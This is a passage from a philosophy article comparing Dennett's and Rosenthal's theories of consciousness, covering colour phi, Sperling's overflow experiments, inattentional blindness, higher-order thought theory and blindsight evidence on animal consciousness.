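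Dennett and Kinsbourne demanded an independent reason for treating any brain event as the start of consciousness. If scientists discovered a property that brain events suddenly gain and later lose, someone would still have to explain why gaining it amounts to becoming conscious. Saying that events with this property "glow in the dark" would not be enough.

Rosenthal can meet this demand, because his reasons for the transitivity principle don't depend on colour phi. If he is also right that awareness of a state is what makes it conscious, it is not arbitrary to say that the state becomes conscious when that awareness begins. Yet Dennett and Kinsbourne had counted him as an ally. They said his 1992 commentary on their paper showed that any choice between the Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations would be arbitrary, even on a view that explains consciousness by a person's awareness of her own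 states.

In *Get Real*, Dennett also complains that Rosenthal's account becomes blurry as Rosenthal develops the details. An example in the reply to commentators suggests how this could happen. The brain may form the contents *pink* and *elephant* in different places at slightly different times, and must then combine them into the thought that there is a pink elephant, so even this simple thought may have no exact beginning. The same may be true of the thought that one is now seeing a red spot, which is no simpler.

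But this blurring need not matter. Suppose the thought takes 50 milliseconds to form and the brain revises the colour 150 milliseconds after that. The revision clearly comes later, even if nobody can say to the millisecond when the thought began. To rule out Rosenthal's answer, Dennett and Kinsbourne would have to show that higher-order thoughts form so gradually that they are still forming when the brain revises the colour.

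Rosenthal has explained what would make the Orwellian or the Stalinesque account right, but he has not shown how to tell which one is, and his test seems hard to carry out. He points out that brain recordings cannot settle whether the revision came before or after the start of consciousness unless scientists already have an independent way to time both. The same problem arises for higher-order thoughts. Suppose researchers found, early in a colour phi trial, the brain activity that normally accompanies reports of a stationary red spot. An Orwellian would say that the subject had briefly been aware of seeing a stationary spot. A Stalinesque theorist could answer that this activity is only a stage in forming the higher-order thought.

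### How late can a perception change?

Researchers can at least measure how long after a stimulus another event can alter what people say they perceived. Libet found that stimulating the cortex directly could modify the sensation from an earlier pulse on the skin. This usually worked only within 200 milliseconds, but sometimes after more than 500. Dennett and Kinsbourne warned that Libet had tested very few people and that nobody had replicated the work. When a commentator proposed an average "editorial" period of about 200 milliseconds, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1995) accepted in *Multiple Drafts* that this might be roughly right. But they did not think the period was constant, because the brain might deal more quickly with an event it expects than with an ambiguous one.

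In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues showed that a later event can also help people see something they would otherwise have missed. They flashed a striped patch so faint that people often failed to notice it. Between 100 and 400 milliseconds later, they drew attention to one side of the screen. If the patch had been on that side, people were better at saying which way the stripes tilted and reported seeing the patch more clearly. Sergent and colleagues concluded that the late cue had made people conscious of the patch. An Orwellian could say that people were already conscious of it for a moment, and that the cue stopped them from forgetting it.

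In a 2016 follow-up, the same group asked people to reproduce the tilt of the stripes. The cue mostly reduced pure guesses and did little to make the other answers more precise. This would make sense if the cue brought an unseen patch into consciousness. But it would also make sense if people either keep or lose the whole memory of a faint patch, so the result does not rule out the Orwellian explanation.

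In an experiment on how the brain combines features over time, published in 2009, Michael Herzog and his colleagues showed people a vertical line whose lower half was shifted slightly to one side, followed immediately by a line whose lower half was shifted the other way. People saw a single line that blended the two shifts. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex could change how much each shift contributed, even when it came several hundred milliseconds after the lines.

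In 2019 Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Herzog used a display in which lines seem to spread outwards in two streams. If one line in a stream has a shift, the others in that stream seem to have it too. If several lines have shifts, people see only the combined result and can't report each shift separately. Shifts combined in this way over periods of up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. But two shifts that were close together in time did not combine if they fell in different periods.

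Herzog believes that the brain processes features unconsciously for periods of up to 400 milliseconds, and that people then become conscious of the result all at once. This is a Stalinesque view. The end of a period poses a difficulty for step 5 of Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument, because it is a definite event that someone could reasonably propose as the start of consciousness. But an Orwellian can say that people are conscious of each shift as it appears, and that the brain combines their memories of the shifts when the period ends.

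More recently, Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel reviewed effects of this kind and concluded that conscious vision is too slow to guide rapid action. In 2025 Rosenthal cited their work to support the claim that perceptual information affects behaviour before it becomes conscious. If Fleming and Michel are right, the Stalinesque reply to the button-press test is quite plausible. But late revision is evidence of late consciousness only if it happens before people become conscious of the stimulus, and an Orwellian says it happens afterwards. The Cogitate Consortium's brain recordings, also from 2025, do not settle the question either, because the experimenters did not use later events to change how the pictures looked.

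None of these experiments could decide the question directly, because both explanations predict the same reports. Dennett and Kinsbourne went further and said both could account for any data "we can imagine getting in the future". This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's view that a good theory might help to settle the same question about masked priming. A theory might help with colour phi too. Suppose scientists found a brain event that, in ordinary cases, always occurred before people could report a stimulus, remember it or use it in planning, and found that blocking the event removed all three abilities. If the event occurred for a stationary red spot before the brain had registered green, this would be some evidence for the Orwellian explanation.

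## Can experience differ from what its subject believes about it?

According to an Orwellian explanation of colour phi, people had an experience that they no longer believe they had, because their memory has changed. Some philosophers think experience and belief can differ even at a single moment. Block holds that people experience more than they can report or think about. Rosenthal allows that a person can think she is seeing something when she is in no visual state at all. Dennett denied that anyone can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they are, and he thought that when someone believes in an experience that doesn't exist, only the belief needs explaining.

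### Sperling's letters

People who glimpse a group of letters often say they saw more of them than they can name afterwards. Sperling (1960) tested this in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. He showed five people cards for 50 milliseconds each. The fullest cards had twelve letters and numbers in three rows of four, and when people tried to write down everything on one, they got an average of 4.3 symbols right.

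On other trials they had to report only one row, indicated by a high, middle or low tone that sounded after the card had disappeared. They got about three of the four symbols right. Since they could not know beforehand which row they would need, Sperling reasoned that they must have had about as much information about the other two rows. He multiplied their average score by three and estimated that 9.1 of the twelve symbols were available just after the flash. When the tone came a second later, people got only 38% of the row right, which works out at 4.6 symbols for the whole card.

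Block argues in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* that people are conscious of the shapes of nearly all the letters, clearly enough to tell them apart, but can get only three or four into working memory, the small store they use for thinking and reporting. On his view, people experience the other letters without ever forming a belief about which letters those are, which he calls overflow.

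Sperling measured how much information people had, and some of it might have been unconscious. In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), Cohen and Dennett proposed that before the tone, a person is conscious of the few letters she has attended to and that there are others she can't identify. On their account, her brain stores the other letters' identities unconsciously. The tone draws her attention to one row, and she becomes conscious of its letters before the stored information decays.

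They compare this with reading. George McConkie and Keith Rayner had a computer track readers' eyes and put rows of Xs in place of the words they weren't looking at. The readers didn't notice. They apparently had the impression of a page full of text without being conscious of most of its letters.

Block finds it hard to understand how someone could see a letter that has no particular shape. This may be less strange than he thinks, since a person can be aware of a grove of trees without being aware of the shape of each tree. Block makes a stronger objection when he says there is no independent evidence for the detailed unconscious memory of the letters that Cohen and Dennett's account requires.

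Both sides have to interpret what people say about the experiment. Sperling's observers insisted that they had seen more than they could report, and Block believes them. Dennett gave people complete authority over how things seem to them, so he can agree that the observers seemed to see all the letters. He would add that this general belief does not require a detailed experience of each letter. But participants may insist on having seen more less often than Block supposes. When researchers repeated experiments of this kind with questionnaires and interviews, participants described their experience in quite different ways, and most of the descriptions did not support overflow.

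Cohen and Dennett also cite an experiment in which researchers put rotated or mirror-image letters among normal ones. Participants sometimes reported normal letters where there were none, which suggests they overestimated how much they saw. But Block points out that the researchers had reduced the contrast and followed the letters with a mask. People could report only about 1.5 of the four letters in each row, so most of the extra information that Sperling found was lost. They also made these mistakes only 10% to 15% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people experience under Sperling's conditions.

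### Memory that lasts for seconds

Block relies more heavily on experiments by a group at the University of Amsterdam. In one, people saw eight upright or horizontal rectangles for a quarter of a second. After a blank interval, a second display appeared, in which one rectangle might have turned. A marker showed which rectangle to compare. When the marker appeared with the second display, people performed as if they remembered about four of the eight. When it appeared during the blank interval, they performed as if they remembered seven after one second, six after 2.5 seconds and five after four seconds.

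Four seconds is too long for an afterimage in the eye to explain the result. The larger memory also seems to differ from working memory, because a magnetic pulse to part of the right prefrontal cortex reduced working memory and left the larger one intact. Block thinks the larger memory is conscious because unconscious memory seems too weak to explain the result. In an experiment he cites, people who said they had seen nothing compared the tilt of a hidden striped patch with that of a later one. They were right only slightly more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

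The comparison is not quite fair, because the experimenters had masked the striped patch to make it hard to see, while the rectangles were in plain view. An unconscious memory of something clearly visible could be much stronger than one of something nearly invisible.

In *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, Gross and Flombaum deny that experiments with late cues support Block, stressing that perception is probabilistic. If the brain holds uncertain estimates of all the items, a cue might help it improve its estimate of one. A subject's success with the cued rectangle would then not prove that she already had an equally precise picture of the other seven.

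Phillips, in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, suggests that the tone in Sperling's experiment changes the experience itself, much as later taps change where people feel earlier ones. If the high tone leads someone to experience the top row in detail, it doesn't follow that she would also have experienced the bottom row in detail. This is a good alternative explanation when the tone follows the card almost at once. Phillips does not apply it to the Amsterdam experiments, which he thinks fail to establish overflow for other reasons.

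### A colour area cut off from the rest of the brain

Cohen and Dennett also argue that no experiment could confirm that people have experiences to which they have no access. They imagine surgeons who isolate the parts of a woman's visual cortex that process colour. These areas go on working as before but can no longer send signals to the areas involved in attention, memory, speech and emotion. When she looks at a red apple, she recognises it by its shape and says that she sees no colour. If red used to make her tense, it no longer does.

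Suppose a theory identifies consciousness of colour with a certain kind of activity inside the colour areas. The woman still has that activity, so the theory implies that she is conscious of red. But she sincerely denies it, and nothing in her thoughts, feelings or behaviour suggests that she is. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against the theory if this does not. They conclude that theories that separate experience from all its functions are outside science.

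Their point does not depend on outward behaviour. On their view, a completely paralysed person can be conscious because she can still attend to what she hears and remember it. They also consider connecting the isolated colour area to a loudspeaker. The area would report nothing, because it cannot choose something to say. If engineers added the ability to choose and describe, any reports of colour would come from the resulting larger system.

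Block replies that this argument does not apply to overflow, which does not require inaccessible experiences. People cannot report all of Sperling's letters, but they could have reported any one of them if the right tone had sounded, just as most lottery tickets must lose even though any one could have won. Block is right that the isolated colour area is a different case, but he still needs a reason to think the unreported letters were conscious. If the reason is that they were available for report, he is close to explaining consciousness by what a content can do, as Dennett wanted.

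Cohen and Dennett go too far in calling the rival theories untestable. A scientist who thinks that activity in the colour areas is enough for experience could treat the woman's denial as refuting that theory. The scientist could also test it on people with undamaged brains, by checking whether the activity ever occurs when they attend to a colour patch and sincerely say they see no colour. The theory would be untestable only if its defenders refused to count any denial as evidence against it.

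### Missing changes, colours and shapes

Change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a picture, does not establish whether experience is less detailed than people believe. Cohen and Dennett say that viewers who were conscious of every detail would notice the change immediately. But viewers may consciously see both versions and fail to compare them, which is why Block considers the term "change blindness" misleading.

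People can also fail to notice that colour is missing from the edges of their vision, which is more striking because noticing it doesn't require searching for a small detail. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson had people look around realistic scenes in virtual-reality headsets. The headsets tracked their eyes and removed colour from everything except the area they were looking at. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the viewers noticed nothing wrong.

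In *What is visible across the visual field?*, Haun (2021) used a detailed model of human vision to estimate what people can detect in natural scenes. He found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness or sharpness between the centre of vision and the periphery. People may therefore have enough information to experience colour in the periphery, even if many don't notice when it disappears. It may be wrong, then, to conclude that these viewers had never experienced much colour there.

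How accurately people judge their peripheral vision depends on the task. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge how varied the colours were in parts of a display they were hardly attending to (*Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*). People did worse in the periphery, and their confidence ratings reflected this. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) connects awareness of peripheral colour with memory of the scene. If memory leads a viewer to believe she is seeing green trees at the edge of a grey display, Dennett and Rosenthal could both say that this is how it seems to her. She is mistaken about the display, but not necessarily about her experience.

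Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the viewers who are counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested 25,000 people to find out whether people are really blind to what they miss. In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of these people chose correctly.

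Guessing would give 50%. The result is what one would expect if about 27% of the people who denied noticing anything knew where the line was and the rest guessed. It could also be that many people each had a little information. In later experiments, people also did better than chance at reporting features such as the line's colour. Even those who were confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

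Nartker and colleagues also included trials without an extra object, to measure how willing people were to say yes. In their fifth experiment, 71% of people said they had noticed something when the object was there, and 7.2% when it was not. The researchers calculated from these figures that people were biased towards saying no. So some people who count as blind in these experiments may have had a faint impression and decided not to mention it.

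If so, their experience may have matched their beliefs and differed only from what they said. Some might also have seen the line and not thought it unusual. But blindsight patients can also answer better than chance, so such answers alone do not prove that anyone was conscious of the line. The experiment is strong evidence that people who answer no can still take in something, but much weaker evidence about what they experienced.

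Asking people to rate how clearly they saw something does not remove the problem. In 2025 Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues reported that punishing people with unpleasant sounds and loss of money changed the standard they used to rate clarity. They concluded that such ratings do not reliably measure consciousness. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) questioned this conclusion in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, pointing out that no one can independently establish that a stimulus was unseen. Changes in the ratings might reflect changes in how people use the scale, in what they are aware of, or in both. Rosenthal would need to distinguish these possibilities before using the ratings as evidence of higher-order thoughts.

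### Experiments without reports

If reports are so easy to influence, researchers might try to study experience without them. For example, in binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and people usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture changes. If the pictures contain patterns moving in opposite directions, a person's eyes tend to follow the pattern she currently sees, so a camera can record the switches without her reporting them.

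In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used eye movements and pupil size to track switches in perception during binocular rivalry. When people reported each switch, the frontal parts of their brains were much more active than when they only watched. This suggests that some of the frontal activity in earlier studies came from reporting or thinking about the switches. But Block (2020) cites recordings by Vishal Kapoor and others in which prefrontal neurons' firing followed changes in perception during rivalry, even though no reports were required.

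Block does not think such recordings settle the matter, because a monkey that has nothing else to do may still think about what it sees, and so have access to it, even without reporting it. In 2015, Jan Brascamp and colleagues tried to remove more of this access with displays whose switches were too inconspicuous for people to report. These switches produced almost no activity in frontal areas. But if people cannot tell that a switch has happened, researchers need some other reason to call it a change in experience and not only a change in visual processing.

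In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, Phillips argues that neither experiments like Sperling's nor experiments without reports have solved this problem. Block bet in 2012 that scientists would settle within ten years whether phenomenal consciousness requires access, but they have not. The experiments do support the more limited conclusion that people take in more than they report, but this is compatible with Dennett's view that the surplus is unconscious.

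### Three people with the same thought

The opposite mismatch would be believing that one is having an experience without having it. Mandik imagines three people, here called Anna, Ben and Clare, who each have the higher-order thought "I am seeing a red apple". Anna is having a visual experience of a red apple, and Ben is having one of a green apple. Clare is in no visual state at all, so her higher-order thought is empty.

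On a *relational* reading of Rosenthal's theory, a conscious state requires an existing first-order state and a higher-order thought about it. Anna has both, so she has a conscious visual state. Clare has the same thought but lacks the first-order state, so she has no conscious visual state, even though it seems to her that she is seeing a red apple. If phenomenal consciousness consists in how a person's mental life seems to her, Clare is phenomenally conscious without having a conscious state.

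On a *non-relational* reading, the higher-order thought is enough for a conscious experience. Clare counts as being in a conscious state of seeing red, but that state exists only as the object of her thought, just as a treasure nobody buried exists only as the object of someone's search. What it is like for Clare is the same as what it is like for Anna, and Ben's experience seems red to him too. Rosenthal accepts this reading. He says that for there to be something it is like to be in a state is just for it to seem to a person that she is in it.

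Gennaro prefers the relational reading. He points out that higher-order theorists set out to explain what makes a first-order state conscious, and he thinks a state must exist before anything can make it conscious. He also doubts that an unconscious thought could produce an experience on its own. Rosenthal can answer that the perception still matters, because it normally causes the higher-order thought and guides what a person does. But if Clare's experience is the same as Anna's, the perception makes no difference to what the experience is like.

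In "The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct" (2011), Block objected that Rosenthal cannot consistently say which of Clare's states is conscious. Rosenthal says that Clare's higher-order thought is sufficient for a conscious state, and that no state is conscious unless its subject is aware of it. The conscious state cannot be her perception, since she has none, or her higher-order thought, since she has no further thought about it.

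Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg replied that consciousness is mental appearance. The conscious state is the one Clare seems to herself to be in, and that state may not exist. This avoids the contradiction, but "Clare is in a conscious state" no longer means that any of her states is conscious. Jacob Berger puts the view more clearly by saying that consciousness is primarily a property of people, not of their states. Clare is then conscious in a certain way because of how her mind appears to her. But the theory no longer mainly explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states, which is what Rosenthal set out to explain.

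Block's objection is harder to answer when the experience is pain. Pain is awful, and people will do almost anything to stop it. Block sees no reason why merely thinking that one is in pain should be awful or drive anyone to act this way. Rosenthal and Weisberg would say that if it seems to someone that she is in terrible pain, then that is what it is like for her. This may be true of how she would describe her condition, but the thought alone might not make her heart race or her muscles tense. Rosenthal has to explain whether she would still be suffering if her body did not react in these ways.

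### Possible examples of empty thoughts

Rosenthal suggests that empty higher-order thoughts occur in real life, as when a dental patient feels pain under the drill although the relevant nerve is dead. He thinks fear, noise and vibration cause the patient to think he is in pain. Once the dentist explains this, the patient feels only the vibration.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests two simpler explanations. The patient may be vividly imagining a pain, or expecting pain may cause a real one even though nothing is happening in his tooth, much as expecting relief from a placebo can reduce pain. In either case, he has a first-order state for his thought to be about.

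Patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but say they can see, look like better candidates. If damage has destroyed a patient's visual states and he still has the thought that he is seeing his doctor's face, that thought is empty. On the non-relational reading, there is still something it is like for him to see the face. But he might have visual imagery that he mistakes for sight, or he might have concluded that he can see without having the kind of direct awareness Rosenthal requires. We can't tell from his confident answers which of these is true.

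People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and have vivid visual hallucinations, often of faces or patterns. They usually know that what they see is not there, so they are not confused as Anton's patients are. Hakwan Lau and Richard Brown discuss rare patients who hallucinate despite extensive damage to the primary visual cortex. If first-order visual experience depends on that area, as some of their opponents believe, these hallucinations may be experiences without the usual first-order states.

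Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup argued in 2014 that the rare cases of people who hallucinate visually after losing their primary visual cortex are not evidence that people misrepresent their own states. Later stages of the visual system can survive the loss of the primary visual cortex. In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues scanned people with Charles Bonnet syndrome and found activity in specialised visual areas that matched what they were hallucinating, such as a colour area during coloured hallucinations. These people had first-order states for their higher-order thoughts to be about. The rare cases are a problem for anyone who thinks visual experience requires the primary visual cortex, but they don't establish that a higher-order thought alone is enough for it.

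### Equal performance, unequal awareness

Lau and Passingham's 2006 experiment provides less extreme evidence for higher-order theories. They showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask after roughly 30 or 100 milliseconds. People identified the shape about equally well at both delays, but at the longer one they more often said that they had seen it and not just guessed.

On Rosenthal's theory, the reports could differ because people more often had a thought about their perception when the mask came later. But people may also have used different standards at the two delays, as Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012. The perceptions themselves may also have differed despite equal accuracy, since a shape might have looked brighter or lasted longer at one delay without being easier to identify as a square. Someone who explains awareness by the quality of the first-order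 perception could then explain the difference in reports without higher-order thoughts.

Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active after the longer delay. If higher-order thoughts depend on the prefrontal cortex, disrupting it should reduce people's awareness without making them worse at the task. Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported a result like this in 2010. After magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex, people identified shapes as well as before, but their visibility ratings predicted less accurately whether they had answered correctly. Daniel Bor and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2017.

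Evidence from brain damage is also a problem for this version of the theory. Even extensive prefrontal damage does not abolish conscious experience, whereas damage to the visual cortex can cause blindness. Prefrontal activity is also low when people are absorbed in a film. But Gennaro thinks that higher-order thoughts probably depend mainly on other areas, such as parts of the parietal cortex. The evidence therefore counts more against the proposal that these thoughts occur in the prefrontal cortex than against the claim that consciousness requires them.

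The Cogitate Consortium found little prefrontal information about some plainly visible features. A higher-order theorist who places higher-order thoughts in the prefrontal cortex therefore has to say either that these thoughts contain few details or that they represent details in a way the recordings could not detect. Rosenthal cannot easily accept the first answer, because he thinks a person's higher-order thought determines how much detail she is conscious of.

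None of these experiments tests whether an empty higher-order thought is enough for an experience. To do that, researchers would have to produce the thought without the perception. Electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex can make patients hallucinate or feel emotions, which is the sort of result Rosenthal might predict. But the stimulation may also activate sensory areas connected to the prefrontal cortex, so researchers would have to check that those areas stayed inactive.

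### How close Rosenthal comes to Dennett

On the non-relational reading, what an experience is like depends entirely on how a person's mind seems to her. Dennett thought much the same. As Mandik interprets him, nothing independent of a person's belief about her experience makes that belief true. An investigator relying only on what Anna, Ben and Clare said about the apple would record the same heterophenomenological world for all three, and Dennett and Rosenthal would both say that the apple seems the same to them.

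However, Rosenthal and Dennett would describe Ben differently. Rosenthal thinks Ben has a perception with a green mental quality and wrongly believes that it is red. Researchers could find this out by testing which colours Ben can tell apart. So for Rosenthal, a belief about one's own mind can be false even though it determines what one's experience is like. Dennett could accept every test result and agree that Ben's brain has registered green, but he would deny that Ben therefore has a hidden green experience that his belief misdescribes.

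Clare is a harder case for Dennett because he ascribed beliefs by interpreting everything a person says and does. If she says she sees a red apple but never reaches for it, cannot say where it is and does not expect anyone else to see it, an interpreter might reasonably doubt that she believes what she says. Rosenthal can still hold that she has the thought, even if it doesn't affect what she does.

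Dennett and Rosenthal differ most over pain. Patients who have taken morphine sometimes say their pain feels just as it did but they no longer mind it. Lycan suggested that these patients might be aware of a pain that is no longer there. If their higher-order thoughts have not changed, Rosenthal should say that what it is like for them to be in pain has not changed either. Dennett would say that much of what made it pain has gone, because it no longer disrupts what they are doing. Dennett's account better explains why the patients feel relief, but he still has to explain why they say the pain feels the same.

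## Animals, infants and machines

Unlike a patient on morphine, who can say that the pain feels the same, animals and infants cannot describe their experience. So neither Dennett nor Rosenthal can study them in the usual way, by asking what they believe about it.

### Dennett's rules

In the 1995 article "Animal Consciousness: What Matters and Why", Dennett proposed that scientists first develop a theory of human consciousness and then find out which of its features apply to which animals. Rosenthal accepts this and divides it into two rules. Scientists should answer the question of animal consciousness by applying their best theory, and they should base that theory on people, because we know what "conscious" refers to from the human case.

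Dennett thought investigators could describe an animal's heterophenomenological world from its behaviour and nervous system, although this is harder than working from words. He suggested starting with a game in which one player imagines what it is like to be a certain animal and the other looks for facts that rule the description out. A deer can't be admiring an orange sunset, because deer do not distinguish colours such as orange. A bat can't use its sonar to recognise an eagle far away, because the sonar reaches only a few metres. Experiments could test whether the bat can tell spread feathers from closed ones at two metres. If nobody can find a reason to reject a description, Dennett would accept it provisionally as an account of what it is like to be that animal, which he said is how people treat one another's descriptions.

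A critic could accept every such finding and still suspect that the bat is a zombie, which processes all this information without experiencing anything. Dennett thought this suspicion came from imagining a Cartesian Theater, where an inner viewer receives the results of the brain's work. If people need no such viewer, there is no reason to ask whether bats have one.

Dennett also inferred what an animal cannot think from how it lives. To have a secret, an animal must know that others lack some information and be able to keep it from them. Antelopes live in herds and never get the chance to hide information from each other, so he doubted that an antelope could form a secret plan. He also thought that a bat cannot wonder whether it is Friday, or even whether it is a bat.

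He was less clear about whether animals are conscious at all. In 1991 he declined to answer yes or no, because he did not think consciousness is something a creature either has or lacks. He said that animals without language enjoy a "dramatically truncated" sort. In 1995 he was stricter, writing that consciousness requires a way of organising information that human beings quickly acquire and no other species does, although some may acquire something similar. A snake that hunts with one sense at a time, for example, may lack this organisation. Dennett said that it is not like anything to be a pair of oxen, even if it is like something to be one ox, and he suspected that a single animal's brain might be less unified than its body suggests.

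Rosenthal takes Dennett to have concluded that animals probably never have conscious states. This follows from first-person operationalism if animals have no beliefs about their own consciousness, but it doesn't follow from Dennett's comparison of consciousness with fame. A smell that affects what a dog remembers, expects and does next has a good deal of influence in the dog's brain, even though the dog can't talk about it. Dennett's two standards usually lead to the same conclusion about people, but they seem to lead to different conclusions about dogs.

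### Behavioural markers and the monkey Helen

Many researchers would rather not wait for a theory of consciousness before studying it in animals. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that theorists do not agree on one, and that they have to relax the conditions of a theory based on people before applying it to other species. He instead looks for behavioural markers, which are things animals do that indicate consciousness. His "facilitation hypothesis" is that conscious perception helps with a cluster of abilities more than unconscious perception does. One candidate is learning to connect two events separated by a pause. If an animal had the whole cluster for clearly visible stimuli and lost it when experimenters masked them, Birch would count this as evidence that the animal had consciously seen the unmasked stimuli.

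The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks researchers should assume from the start that animals are conscious, and study how consciousness differs between species. She and Birch both worked on the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024. Gutfreund (2024) reports in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* that the declaration's supporters see robust evidence of conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and consider it plausible in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* is more cautious. It describes growing evidence that various species have working memory, episodic memory and other abilities that go with consciousness in people, but treats this as an initial indication, not proof.

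Rosenthal objects that disagreement among theorists does not show that every theory is wrong. He also argues that markers can reveal mental states but not whether they are conscious, because unconscious states guide behaviour too. His main counterexample is a rhesus macaque called Helen. In the 1960s, researchers in Weiskrantz's laboratory at Cambridge removed her primary visual cortex. After adjusting, she could steer around objects, pick up tiny ones and catch flies in midair. People with the same damage say they cannot see, so Rosenthal concludes that Helen did all this without conscious vision.

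If Rosenthal is right, fluent and sustained behaviour is not enough to establish consciousness. But nobody could ask Helen what she saw, and LeDoux and colleagues say that her subjective experience was unclear. The comparison with humans is also weakest on fluent behaviour, where Rosenthal most needs it. Only one known patient, TN, has blindsight across his whole visual field, and he can walk around obstacles but less easily than Helen did. Rosenthal suggests that TN, who was 52 when the damage occurred, was too used to relying on conscious vision. Helen may instead have regained some conscious vision. Monkeys that suffer this damage in their first year may regain it because another part of the brain takes over, but Helen was at least two.

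Helen's case is also weaker evidence against Birch's hypothesis than against the idea that any skilled behaviour is a sign of consciousness. Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, notes that other monkeys with damage to the visual cortex could not recognise fruit or model snakes in the blind part of their visual field. Birch would expect this sort of loss, whereas Rosenthal would attribute it to weaker visual signals. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to compare conscious and unconscious perceptions of equal strength.

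### Matching sights with sounds

Rosenthal has to explain why an animal would ever have thoughts about its own mind. He can't say that they evolved because consciousness is useful, since he doubts that it is much use. He starts instead with human infants, who must learn that the sight of their mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and that a surface that looks curved will also feel curved. He cites research on people who had only just gained their sight and could not match what they saw with what they had felt. His argument has four steps:

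1. To learn which sights go with which sounds, an infant must represent the two sensations as going together.
2. No single sense can represent this, since sight does not represent sounds and hearing does not represent colours.
3. The infant must therefore have a simple thought that one kind of sensation goes with another.
4. This thought is about the infant's own sensations, so it is a higher-order thought and makes them conscious.

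Other animals have to learn such connections, so Rosenthal concludes that a great many of them have conscious sensations. Dennett's snake would be a poor candidate for conscious sensations on both Rosenthal's argument and Dennett's, because it apparently does not connect what it sees with what it smells.

The first step is doubtful. An infant could learn that a certain face goes with a certain voice, which is a fact about its mother, not its sensations. Rosenthal replies that the infant has no access to faces and voices apart from the sensations they cause. But on his own theory, a person can perceive an apple without being aware of perceiving it, so an infant could use its sensations to learn about its mother without having thoughts about those sensations.

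The argument may also imply that too many animals have higher-order thoughts. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues reported that bumblebees could recognise objects by sight after only feeling them in the dark, and by touch after only seeing them. If matching objects across senses requires higher-order thoughts, then bees have such thoughts. Rosenthal could accept this, but it seems more likely that the matching requires less than he supposes.

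He has better evidence about apes and some monkeys. Some of these animals can monitor and control their own cognitive processes, which he argues requires them to represent their own mental states. Chimpanzees also take account of what other chimpanzees can see. If a chimpanzee can think that a rival sees a piece of food, it may have the concept it needs to think that it sees the food itself. But it might only be tracking where the rival's eyes are pointing.

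Dennett doubted that animals without language could have thoughts about their mental states. Rosenthal nearly agrees when those states are themselves thoughts. He believes that children first hear adults say what people think, and then learn to describe others and themselves in this way. They learn that when they are ready to say something, they can also say that they think it. Eventually they become aware of their thoughts without noticing any readiness to speak. Nonverbal behaviour does not match the content of a thought as a sentence does, so Rosenthal concludes that animals and infants too young to speak have no conscious thoughts. A dog might consciously smell meat while its belief that dinner is coming remains unconscious.

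He considers it an advantage that most people are confident about animals' sensations and unsure about their thoughts. This helps his case only a little. He describes one way a creature could become aware of its thoughts and says other ways are unlikely, but he gives little reason to rule them out.

### Three monkeys and a square

An experimenter can train a monkey to press a button when it sees a light, but only by rewarding it many times. Dennett objected that the press might then be a conditioned response to a visual state that is not conscious. Rosenthal agrees that this is a problem for direct tests of consciousness and proposes an indirect test, based on an experiment Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995.

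Cowey and Stoerig studied three macaques whose primary visual cortex was missing on the left side. In people, this loss causes blindness on the right. In one task, a monkey touched the middle of a screen, a light flashed in one of the corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where the light had been. The monkeys chose the correct place more than 90% of the time, even when the light was on the right. In another task, they learned to touch a separate square on trials with no light. They touched the light's position when it appeared on the left, but when it appeared on the right they touched the square, even though touching the light's position would still have earned a reward.

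Blindsight patients behave similarly, so Rosenthal takes a touch on the square as a sign that the monkey did not consciously see the light. The monkeys never touched the square for lights on the left, and he infers that they consciously saw those. Dennett worried that a conditioned response might come from an unconscious state, but Rosenthal thinks the experiment avoids this problem because the response is supposed to show that the state *is* unconscious.

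This deals with only half of the worry. Suppose a monkey has no conscious vision, but lights on the left produce strong signals in its brain and lights on the right produce weak ones. It could learn through training to touch the light's position after a strong signal, and the square after a weak signal or none. It would then behave just as Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys did. Dennett would question Rosenthal's assumption that those monkeys touched the square because they were unaware of a light. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, similarly distinguish a patient's yes or no, which they call an introspective report, from a monkey's answer, which they call an economic decision to obtain a reward.

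Another experiment makes Dennett's worry more realistic. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, macaques searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. They learned from the cue even when it appeared in the blind part of their visual field, so vision that Rosenthal considers unconscious can drive learning by reward. But the monkeys kept searching after a cue in the blind field, whereas they stopped after one in the normal field. The researchers suggest that the monkeys were less confident of having found the area when the cue was in the blind field, which might reflect a lack of awareness or just a weaker signal.

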